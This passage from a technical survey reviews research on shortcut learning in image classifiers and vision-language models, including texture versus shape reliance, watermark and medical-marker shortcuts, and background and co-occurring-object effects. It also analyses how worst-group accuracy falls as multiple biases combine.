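Burgert and colleagues propose removing one cue from an ordinary photograph and measuring how much accuracy remains, instead of putting cues in conflict. They reduce texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and remove colour by converting the image to greyscale. To disrupt shape, they cut the image into squares and shuffle them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall arrangement, or global shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts, or local shape.

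The test used 800 photographs from 16 categories. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of any photograph and chose from written class names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Texture reduced | Global shape broken up | Local shape broken up | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
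| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the improvement from 27.6% to 61.8% must come from the modern training recipe, which includes longer training and stronger augmentation. Hermann and colleagues also consider training important, though they disagree with Burgert and colleagues about texture.

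The comparison with people puts the networks at a slight disadvantage, because a network's answer counted only if its probability exceeded 0.5. When the researchers instead accepted the most probable category as the answer, the basic ResNet-50 kept 84% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 36% with local shape broken up, which is still a large gap.

Texture matters more when the classes are more fine-grained. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average retained accuracy was 62% with reduced texture and 24% with local shape broken up. 88% of classes depended more on local shape than on texture.

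The pattern also changes with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three fields. For everyday photographs, breaking up shape hurt performance most. Results for medical images varied a good deal, but removing colour often did the most harm, except for chest X-rays, which have no colour. Models trained on satellite and aerial images relied much more on texture, and to some extent on colour.

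### Preference is not reliance

A conflict experiment measures preference, which is the cue a network follows when two cues disagree. A suppression experiment measures reliance, which is how much accuracy falls when one cue is removed. Neither quantity determines the other, as two hypothetical networks show.

Let s be the evidence from shape and t the evidence from texture. Each is +1 or −1 when the cue is visible and 0 when it is missing. Network A scores an image as 2s + 3t and Network B as 3s + 2t, and the sign of the score gives the answer. Both cues are visible in all of Network A's photographs, but the shape is visible in only half of Network B's. Any cue visible in an ordinary photograph is correct.

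| | Shape share in conflicts | Accuracy without texture | Accuracy without shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Network B | 100% | 75% | 100% |

Network A always classifies by texture when texture and shape conflict, but it can do without texture because shape gives the same answer. Network B always classifies by shape in a conflict, yet its answers are random on half of its photographs when texture is removed. ResNet-50 can therefore classify by texture in 78% of conflicts and still keep about 80% of its accuracy when texture is reduced.

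### Unequal damage

Suppression has its own difficulty because it may remove more of one cue than the other. In Burgert and colleagues' image measurements, the bilateral filter used to suppress texture leaves about 52% of it, while the 6 × 6 shuffle used to suppress shape leaves only 18%. A network that relied equally on both cues would probably lose more from the shuffle.

Shuffling also adds artificial lines where the squares meet. As a control, the researchers drew such lines on unshuffled images. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% with the lines alone and 6.9% after shuffling. The lines lower the score a lot by themselves, but they don't explain the whole drop.

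Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. They described every image by a fixed set of handcrafted measurements and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index is

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

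If an alteration reduces J from 2.0 to 1.2, for example, the index is 0.4. Jiang and colleagues then compared blurring, which reduces texture, with smooth warping, which disrupts shape, at similar index values. All five CNNs retained less accuracy under blurring than under warping. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of Burgert and colleagues' result.

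The matching may not have caused this reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur and shuffling with warping. At the example settings they chose before any matching, blur already did more damage than warping to four of the five CNNs. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping. Blur also damages shape, since it left only 57% on one of their two measures of shape. A better test would apply the index to the original bilateral filter and shuffling. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the alterations, models, dataset and measurements they used. Whether CNNs rely more on texture or on local shape remains open.

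The dispute is partly about what counts as shape and what counts as texture. An owl's eye might fit inside one square of a 6 × 6 grid, which is about 37 pixels wide. Burgert and colleagues would call the eye a local shape, but style transfer can copy details of that size as texture. Small details are also nearly enough to classify ImageNet images. A network limited to 33-pixel windows had the right class among its top five predictions for 86.4% of images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

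Researchers agree more widely that many networks make poor use of global shape, and that a high shape share is not evidence that a network uses it well. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether people and networks could pick the odd one out from a photograph and two scrambled versions with the same local texture. People were right in 85.5% of trials and a standard ResNet-50 in 69.4%. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images was right in only 52.6%, although it had the best score on the conflict images.

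In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested models on pairs of pictures made by rearranging the same 16 squares, for example into a wolf and an elephant. A model gets credit only if it names both pictures correctly. Training on stylised images made little or no difference to this score. Two models with similar ImageNet accuracy could score very differently. A vision transformer, a network built on self-attention, scored 23.6% after ordinary training on labelled images, while a SigLIP model of the same size, trained on captioned images, scored 77.8%.

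### When texture is legitimate evidence

A network can prefer texture or rely on it without using a shortcut. One that calls a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant need not make errors on any real task, because no ordinary photograph contains such a cat. Texture is a core feature when the task depends on it. ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar outlines, and a classifier that ignored their coats would probably confuse some of them. Burgert and colleagues list the Chesapeake Bay retriever and the bath towel among the ImageNet classes that depended unusually strongly on texture. In a satellite image, a repeating pattern may distinguish a field from a residential area.

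Texture becomes a shortcut when the classifier has to recognise the same objects with different surfaces. Hermann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.6% of ImageNet photographs but only 22.4% of drawings of the same classes. Their strongest augmentation raised accuracy on the drawings to 30.5% but lowered it on the photographs to 71.1%, so the original network is still better for someone who only needs to classify photographs like those in ImageNet.

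## Watermarks, hospital markers and co-occurring objects

A classifier can also rely on things that are not part of the object, such as a watermark across the photograph, a metal tag in the corner of an X-ray or the person standing on the skis.

### Cartons with Chinese watermarks

Many training pictures in ImageNet's carton (cardboard box) class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that a standard ResNet-50 gets only 48% of the validation cartons right, compared with 76% across all classes. On the training pictures, maps of the pixels that most affect the model's decisions highlight the watermark.

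To test this, they made ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a transparent watermark over the centre of every image. The watermark is the Chinese word for "shortcut", which differs from the text in the training watermarks, so a model that responds to it is reacting to the presence of such writing and not to its content. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, to 88%. The average probability it gave to "carton" over images of all classes rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%. Across all the models they tested, accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average and carton accuracy rose by 26.7.

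The fall in overall accuracy reflects more than reliance on the shortcut, because a watermark also covers part of the object and would somewhat lower the accuracy even of a model that had never seen a marked carton. The probability of "carton" rose by less than 8 points, so most of ResNet-50's 26.7-point loss of accuracy probably came from other wrong labels. The gain on cartons is more specific evidence of the shortcut, because writing over a box should not make the box easier to recognise.

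CLIP models show a smaller version of the same effect. Li and colleagues tested them zero-shot (without training on ImageNet), and the models' accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points. The likely source is their own training data, since LAION, a public collection of captioned web images that some of these models learned from, also contains cartons with watermarks. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a rise of 12 points means six more cartons classified correctly. The average probability of "carton" on these images is less sensitive to a few borderline cases. It rose by 12 to 14 points in the two CLIP models trained on LAION but by less than 2 in the one trained on OpenAI's original data, so the evidence for that model is weaker.

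This watermark occurred naturally in the field's most popular dataset and went unnoticed for years. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for such cues without knowing them in advance. A vision transformer splits an image into patches, here 196. The researchers remove one patch at a time and record how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. They flag the image if the most influential patch lies outside the object's bounding box. For some ImageNet classes, several models relied strongly on patches outside the box in many images, and watermarks and background artefacts were common causes. Results also differed substantially between networks with the same architecture but different training.

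The method can raise false alarms when the box is wrong or the picture contains a second object. It may also miss a cue that covers many patches, such as a lake, because removing one patch leaves the rest in place.

### Marks in medical images

Technicians often place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. Tokens, scanners and image processing differ between hospitals. If one hospital has more sick patients than another, anything that identifies the hospital also predicts the disease.

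In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where about 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where about 1% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking patients only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, would have scored 0.861 on the first test but 0.5 within any one hospital.

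They also found that a network could identify the source of an X-ray almost perfectly, using the tokens among other regions of the image. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) describes the pneumonia models as relying on the tokens. That is plausible, but a classifier could also use other parts of the image that identify the hospital.

The same problem appeared in COVID-19 classifiers. According to *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that these models had learned artefacts of how hospitals acquired the images instead of signs of disease. Li, Evtimov and colleagues report that such models performed much worse when the hospital tags were removed.

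Chest drains are a more dangerous cue because they are part of the treatment. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a patient who already has a drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) split the positive cases of one such dataset by whether a drain was visible. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Patients without a drain most need the diagnosis, since nobody has treated them yet. Size may also explain some of the gap, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is easier to see.

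Newer models have the same weakness. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites tests in which six CLIP-based models all did better on chest X-rays with drains than on those without. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that a model asked to separate normal from abnormal X-rays used wiring, such as pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, as one of its main visual concepts. Wires indicate that a doctor was already worried about the patient, so detecting them doesn't help a doctor who wants a second opinion.

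Ink is a problem in photographs of moles because dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance of a Convolutional Neural Network for Melanoma Recognition* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested a commercial network on 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles, with and without such markings.

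| | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles cleared |
|---|---|---|
| No markings | 95.7% | 84.1% |
| Skin markings | 100% | 45.8% |
| Markings cropped out | 100% | 97.2% |

The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of X-rays with and without drains, because the moles were the same in every row. The ink can lead to surgery on a healthy person, whereas a classifier that relies on drains can miss disease in a patient without a drain. Cropping solved the problem here, but a drain often lies across the lung, so cropping it out would remove part of what the doctor needs to see.

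### Surroundings as evidence

A person and skis are related, whereas a watermark has nothing to do with cardboard. People also use related context to recognise objects, especially when an object is blurred or partly hidden. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* that context therefore cannot simply be removed. A good classifier should use the skier as evidence of skis but still recognise skis when no person is present.

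Training data give a classifier little chance to learn to recognize an object without its usual companion. In COCO-Stuff, a collection of annotated everyday scenes, Singh and colleagues counted 2,209 images of skis with a person and 29 without. To find the most affected pairs, they divided the average probability a classifier gives an object when its companion is present by the average when the companion is absent. If skis average 0.8 with a person and 0.2 without, the ratio is 4. A high ratio does not prove that the companion's absence caused the drop, because the pictures also differ in other ways. Skateboards without a rider, for example, appear from more varied angles.

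Cutting and pasting gives more control. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and called the result ImageNet-9. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Pasting does some damage by itself, so they compared two kinds of swap. One used a background from another picture of the same class, and the other a background from a random class. The drop from the first to the second is their measure of reliance on the background. For a ResNet-50, the accuracies were:

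| Training data | Original images | Same-class background | Random background | Drop between swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

The first network lost 19.9 points with misleading backgrounds, but it lost 13.9 even when the background came from the right class. The remaining 6.0 may slightly underestimate the effect of misleading backgrounds, since a background from another bird picture can still be wrong for the bird in the foreground. Across all the networks, the drop from right-class to misleading backgrounds was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain this difference; they tested the number of classes and the amount of data as causes and found no support for either.

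An image's background can be enough to classify it. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, classified 40–50% of the original images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues also estimate that standard classifiers need the background for about 35% of images, which the classifiers get right in the original but wrong when the object is pasted onto a random background. The pasting itself must cause some of those failures. When the researchers searched for the worst background for each object, they could make a classifier name the background's class for 87.5% of objects.

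Training on images with random backgrounds made a network 17.3 points more accurate on such images but less accurate on the originals, where the background is useful evidence.

### Degrees of mismatch

ImageNet-9 only distinguishes right backgrounds from random ones. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured the degree of mismatch between object and background. They removed the object from each of 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the hole with invented background, and inserted objects from classes increasingly distant from the original object's class. They used the final-layer weights of ten classifiers to calculate the distance between classes, since similar classes have similar weights. A hen, for instance, is near other birds and far from a television.

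All 35 models did worse as the distance grew, with accuracy falling by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairings. The trend remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position and for visible edges around it. But the curves had different shapes when they defined distance using a dictionary of word meanings or CLIP's text representations. The result is therefore about classes that a classifier treats as related, which are not always the ones people would call related.

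Natural backgrounds mostly interfered with recognition, while some human environments helped it, and accuracy rose with distance. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations.

The researchers also examined one vision transformer to find where information about the object was lost. In some errors, many image patches still indicated the right class, but the network's final summary did not. A procedure that used these patches recovered up to 5.7 points of accuracy, though this was measured on the same images used to develop it. Most of the decline came from images in which few patches indicated the object at all, so a better final step would not have helped.

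### Objects without their usual companions

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, asked what happens when the companion is wrong instead of the background. They scored every pair of objects in COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, by how much more often the two appear together than chance would predict:

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

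Here p(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and p(a,b) is the share that contain both a and b. The score runs from −1 (never together) to 1 (always together), and is 0 for independent objects. If toasters were in 10% of images and microwaves in 5%, both would appear in 0.5% of images if they were independent. If both actually appeared in 2%, the score would be log 4 / −log 0.02, or about 0.35.

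For each object, they compared photographs containing its most typical co-occurring objects with photographs containing its least typical ones. A skateboard might appear with a person in the first set and with a cat in the second. Every type of model scored lower on the second set, by 5.4 to 11.0 points. The models perform different tasks with different scoring rules, so these numbers can't be used to rank them.

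Unusual photographs may also be harder for other reasons, such as smaller or half-hidden objects. The researchers therefore generated 5,523 realistic scenes, each with a chosen object and up to five companion objects. They fine-tuned DINOv3, a network that first learns from unlabelled images, to name the objects. As the number of companion objects rose from zero to four, its score fell from 91.3 to 88.6 when they were typical and from 92.0 to 48.0 when they were atypical.

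Artificial pictures can have defects, so Gairola and colleagues also asked people to list what they saw in an early version of the scenes. People named the main object in 98.3% of scenes with no other objects and in 97.3% of scenes where the other objects never appear with it in COCO. For the same DINOv3 model, the figure fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. The main object was therefore clearly visible, and the model missed it because of the unusual objects shown with it.

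The researchers tested a remedy by pasting unlikely objects into the training images and adding some generated scenes. This removed DINOv3's gap on the artificial test, which had averaged 22.2 points, but reduced the gap on real photographs only from 5.5 to 3.9 points. The difference suggests that real photographs pose a further difficulty, and part of their gap may never have been due to the co-occurring objects. The remedy may also have worked better on the artificial test because some of the added scenes came from the same generator as the test.

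### Vision-language models and missing context

Large vision-language models can answer questions about a picture in words, so researchers usually test them by asking whether an object is present. Published tests of how context affects their answers cover models up to about GPT-5 and Qwen3.5. Better models exist as of late 2026, so the exact scores below are probably out of date.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, had GPT-4 list cues that often accompany an object, such as a street for a fire hydrant. An object detector then found the photographs with the most and the least of each cue. Without the cue, GPT-4o-mini's recognition rate on COCO fell from 88.0% to 67.6%, and Qwen3.5's from 96.9% to 86.4%. The cue also made the models report objects that weren't there. Qwen3.5 did so in 6.8% of pictures with the cue and 0.3% of those without it. These figures describe the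 most harmful cue the procedure found for each object, so a typical cue would have a smaller effect. The researchers warn against using the results to compare models.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, kept the picture the same and changed the question, for example by asking about a vehicle instead of a bat in a photograph of a baseball field. GPT-5 made no mistakes on 50 ordinary questions. On 50 questions about objects that were present but unexpected, or expected but absent, its F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, was about 61 out of 100. The fall exaggerates the effect of context, because an unexpected object may also be smaller or less prominent. On the full benchmark of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6. It found 84.3% of the large objects, compared with 94.3% on an older benchmark with ordinary questions, so size does not explain the whole fall. The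 researchers used GPT-5 itself to decide which of the objects present were unexpected, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Selection is an even bigger concern in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, where Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from GPT-4o's mistakes. They identified 124 misleading associations, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day, and generated new images of each. They kept an association only if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. OpenAI's o3, which was not one of the three, scored 85.5% on ordinary questions and 50.0% on the generated images. Its result is fairer than GPT-4o's, but the benchmark still shows only how bad the effect can be, not how common it is.

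Warning a model about misleading features helps only sometimes. A warning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the generated images from 42.9% to 58.1%, but in Hosseini and colleagues' tests, even naming the most misleading cue made little difference. Fine-tuning worked better. After training on some of the 124 associations, a small Qwen model reached 78.4% on others it had not seen, but its general accuracy fell by about 14 points. As with ImageNet-9, the model seems to have stopped using helpful context as well as misleading context.

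The background of a scene can distract one model but help another name objects correctly. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), masking the background raised the share of objects LLaVA named correctly from 62% to 71%, but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%.

### What scale has reduced

Larger models and datasets have made these failures less severe, but model size and dataset size have different effects. The table compares pairs of models from the watermark and companion tests, and lower numbers are better.

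| Change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, first trained on a billion Instagram images | Accuracy lost to the watermark | 14.1 | 6.5 |
| | Gain on cartons | 32 | 18 |
| Larger vision transformer, same data | Accuracy lost to the watermark | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| | Gain on cartons | 34 | 34 |
| Larger detector network | Gap between typical and atypical companions | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| CLIP model of the same size, 2 billion captioned images instead of 400 million | Gap between typical and atypical companions | 9.5 | 11.0 |

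The larger vision transformer was less affected by watermarks overall, but its gain on cartons did not change. More data reduced the gain on cartons in one case and did not narrow the companion gap in another, probably because extra data help only if they weaken the association. Most web photographs of skis also show skiers, even in a collection five times as large.

Later training can also bring a shortcut back. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested a large network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. The watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 8 points when they retrained only the last layer on ImageNet, and by 18 points when they fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet. The difference is only five carton images, but the average probability of "carton" on those images showed the same pattern.

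A model's size may also affect whether it can set an expectation aside. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, showed models pictures of objects altered to look abnormal, and mentioned the normal answer in the question. GPT-5's accuracy was 78.3% on ordinary pictures and 46.7% on altered ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used similar pictures, such as a peacock with three legs, but put 16 solved examples in the prompt. This raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy on altered pictures by 27.2 points and hardly changed it on ordinary ones. The model could evidently count the legs, but had been answering from what it knew about birds. The two smaller versions, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, gained much less. Both studies are more about expectations of the object itself than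 of its surroundings, so examples may not help as much with a train in an office.

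## How worst-group accuracy falls as biases are added

A photograph can contain a watermark, a typical background and a typical companion object, and a classifier can learn to use all three. It then does worst on images in which all three cues indicate the wrong class. Such images become extremely rare as the number of cues grows.

A task with two classes and k two-valued biases has 2^(k+1) groups. If the biases all have the same bias ratio q and are independent within each class, the share of images that conflict with all of them is (1 − q)^k. The table uses q = 0.95 and a training set of 8,000 images.

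| Biases | Groups | Images that agree with every cue | Images that conflict with every cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 95% | 5% (400 images) |
| 2 | 8 | 90.25% | 0.25% (20 images) |
| 3 | 16 | 85.7% | 0.0125% (1 image) |

Extra biases have one small benefit. With three biases, 14.3% of images conflict with at least one cue, compared with 5% for a single bias, and training on each of these images pushes the classifier somewhat toward the core feature. But only one image in 8,000 conflicts with all three cues.

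The counts change if the biases are not independent. Lipstick and heavy makeup, for example, often occur on the same faces. If two cues always occurred together, 5% of images would conflict with both, and the pair would act as a single cue.

### Two biases in UrbanCars

Li and colleagues, who made the watermarked copy of ImageNet, also built UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted biases. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with a smaller object to its right. The task is to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan or a hatchback, or a country type, such as a pickup or a van. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds include forest roads and field roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country objects include cows, horses and sheep. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car's type in 95%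 of images, independently of each other. Each class has 4,000 training images, so class imbalance cannot explain the results.

A ResNet-50 trained by ERM had an average accuracy of 97.6%, weighted to the training mix. Li and colleagues report the other results as drops from that average: 15.3 points when only the background is uncommon for the car, 11.2 when only the object is, and 69.2 when both are. Subtracting gives three of the accuracies below. The fourth follows because the weighted average has to come to 97.6%:

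$$\frac{97.6 - 0.0475\,(82.3 + 86.4) - 0.0025 \times 28.4}{0.9025} \approx 99.2$$

| Background | Object | Share of training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 90.25% | 99.2% |
| Uncommon | Common | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| Common | Uncommon | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| Uncommon | Uncommon | 0.25% | 28.4% |

When both cues are misleading, the network does much worse than the 50% it would get by guessing. Each row pools urban and country cars, so accuracy on the worst of the eight groups is at most 28.4%.

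If anything, the result overstates how well ERM would do in practice, because Li and colleagues chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on a balanced validation set, which requires labels that most people would not have. When they used validation labels for only the background or only the object, accuracy on images where both were uncommon was still about 29%.

### Why two modest drops make a large one

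Subtracting both drops from 99.2% would predict an accuracy of about 70% when both cues are uncommon. Odds give a much better prediction. An accuracy of 99.2% is 124 right answers for each wrong one. An uncommon background reduces this to 4.65, and an uncommon object reduces it to 6.35. If each cue changes the odds by the same factor whatever the other cue is, the odds with both uncommon are

$$\frac{4.65 \times 6.35}{124} \approx 0.24$$

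which is an accuracy of roughly 19%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, or log-odds, and that is how cues combine in a classifier whose score is a sum of contributions. An accuracy near 100% can hide a large loss of log-odds, since the classifier has evidence to spare. The second loss then comes when little is left.

This calculation is only an illustration. It uses group averages, although images within a group differ in difficulty, and it is very sensitive to the 99.2%. Only about 125 of the 500 test images have both cues common, so an accuracy of 99.2% means a single error. With two errors, the calculation would give 32%. The observed 28.4% lies between the two predictions, so the data are compatible with the effects of the cues simply adding up, without any special interaction.

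*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a network whose score is the sum of one part for the core feature and one for each bias. Cues that agree with an image's label help the network classify it correctly sooner, and cues that disagree slow this down. Early in training, the loss on an image can even rise.

The same thing happens in the small logistic classifier with one core feature and one shortcut. When the shortcut is no larger than the core feature, one step of training gives the core feature a weight of 0.05 and the shortcut a weight of 0.045, and the classifier gets every image right. A second, independent shortcut with the same size and the same ratio of 0.95 also gets a weight of 0.045 after one step. An image that conflicts with one shortcut then has a margin of 0.05 + 0.045 − 0.045 = 0.05, so the classifier still gets it right.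 An image that conflicts with both has a margin of 0.05 − 0.045 − 0.045 = −0.04, so the classifier gets it wrong, even though neither shortcut alone would cause an error. As with a single large shortcut, longer training eventually corrects the error.

All four UrbanCars rows come from a network trained with both biases, so they do not quite measure the effect of adding a bias to a training set. A cleaner experiment would train separate networks on data with one bias and on data with two. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) uses versions of UrbanCars that would allow this, one with only the background bias, one with only the object bias and one with both.

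### Stronger biases instead of more of them

Accuracy also falls when each bias becomes stronger but the number of biases stays the same. In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) tested this by training a seven-layer convolutional network by ERM at three bias ratios. They used FB-CMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with two biases. Each digit has a usual foreground colour and a usual background colour. The middle column is calculated on the assumption that the two colours are independent.

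| Bias ratio q | Training images that conflict with both colours | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1% | 82.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.25% | 57.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 25.5% |

Raising the bias from 0.95 to 0.99 leaves a fifth as many exceptions to each colour and a twenty-fifth as many exceptions to both. With a single colour bias of 0.99, Nam and colleagues' digit network had about twice the unbiased accuracy found here, which suggests that the second colour lowered accuracy. The comparison is loose, though, because the networks and colour schemes were different.

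These figures are overall accuracies, not worst-group accuracies, but they mostly reflect images whose two colours both conflict with the digit, because there are ten colours. If a test set assigns both colours at random, each matches the digit a tenth of the time, and 81% of the images conflict with both. At q = 0.99, where overall accuracy is 25.5%, the network must get at least 8% of these images right, even if it gets all the others right. Its accuracy on them is therefore probably between 8% and 25.5%. Accuracy on the worst group can be no higher, but it would be difficult to measure, since ten digits, ten foreground colours and ten background colours make 1,000 groups.

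Many weak biases together can also leave very few images that conflict with all of them. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduces Biased MNIST, which places a digit in one cell of a 3 × 3 grid. The digit is correlated with seven properties, including the background colour, the texture, the digit's position and the distracting shapes in the other cells. Each property takes its usual value for the digit in 70% of training images, so only 0.3⁷ of the images, or about 0.02%, conflict with all seven. A standard network reached an unbiased accuracy of 42.0%.

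### Added cues that do less harm

A bias in the data lowers accuracy only if the network can use it. In Biased MNIST, accuracy depended much less on the digit's position than on the other properties. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that their convolutional network could not use position, so they added layers that supply each pixel's coordinates. The gap in accuracy between digits in their usual position and digits elsewhere grew from 2.2 to 8.7 points, depending on the training method, to between 11.1 and 25.6 points. The dataset was the same, so the number of biases in it does not explain the difference.

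Cues that a network can use may still differ in strength. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) gave each digit two colours, one on the left of the image and one on the right. Nearly all the training methods it compared did better when only the left colour matched the digit than when only the right one did. Adding biases in a different order could therefore change how much each one appears to reduce worst-group accuracy.

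Adding a second bias can even improve results. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on versions of ImageNet-9 and tested them on images with random backgrounds, random watermarks of varying font, size and position, or both. Networks trained on isolated objects did well. Adding natural backgrounds to the training images gave the worst results, while adding only watermarks lowered results less. Training with both gave results between the two, and adding a second watermark did not change that pattern. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the watermark reduced the network's reliance on the background.

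On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues compared groups of images under one network, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared networks with different training data, so the two results need not conflict. The maximum-margin solution of the small logistic example shows how both can hold. With one shortcut five times as large as the core feature and no conflicting training images, the model misclassifies every new image that conflicts with the shortcut. With a second shortcut of the same size, the core feature supplies 1/51 of the score and each shortcut 25/51. The model now correctly classifies an image that conflicts with only one shortcut, because the shortcuts cancel and the core feature determines the prediction. It still misclassifies an image that conflicts with both, so the second shortcut raises accuracy in some groups but not in the worst one.

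Real networks won't cancel cues so exactly, and the example does not prove that this happened in ImageNet-9. But it does mean that researchers who experiment with added biases should report accuracy separately for images that conflict with one cue and images that conflict with several.

How cues and classes pair up may matter as well. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, generated photorealistic pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place, such as a beach, a jungle or snow. In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own background in 97% of one part of the training data and 87% of another, and all breeds share a neutral background in the rest. In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share two backgrounds equally and the other two breeds share another two. The background then narrows the answer to two breeds but cannot separate them. In both designs, the test images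 show dogs on backgrounds that belonged to other breeds in training. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned by ERM had these accuracies on the test images:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |

On images like the training data, accuracy was 98–99%. The many-to-many versions were harder on average, but the pairing may not be the cause, since their training data contain no exceptions, whereas the one-to-one data include the neutral backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues also chose the difficulty levels by how badly ERM did, and give no theoretical reason for the differences. All the cues are backgrounds, so Spawrious varies the structure of one kind of bias but does not test the effect of adding a second kind.

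### Noise in the lowest score

A measured fall in worst-group accuracy can be partly due to the measurement itself. Each added binary bias doubles the number of groups, so the same test set has fewer images per group. This makes the group accuracies noisier, and the lowest of them is more likely to be low by chance.

Take a classifier whose true accuracy is 80% in every group, so that its true worst-group accuracy is also 80%. With eight groups of 100 test images, each measured accuracy has a standard error of four points. The lowest of eight such measurements is on average about 1.4 standard errors below the truth, which is roughly 74%. For a fixed test set of 800 images, the expected minimum falls steadily as someone annotates more biases:

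| Biases | Groups | Images per group | True accuracy in every group | Expected lowest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 80% | 77% |
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 80% | 74% |
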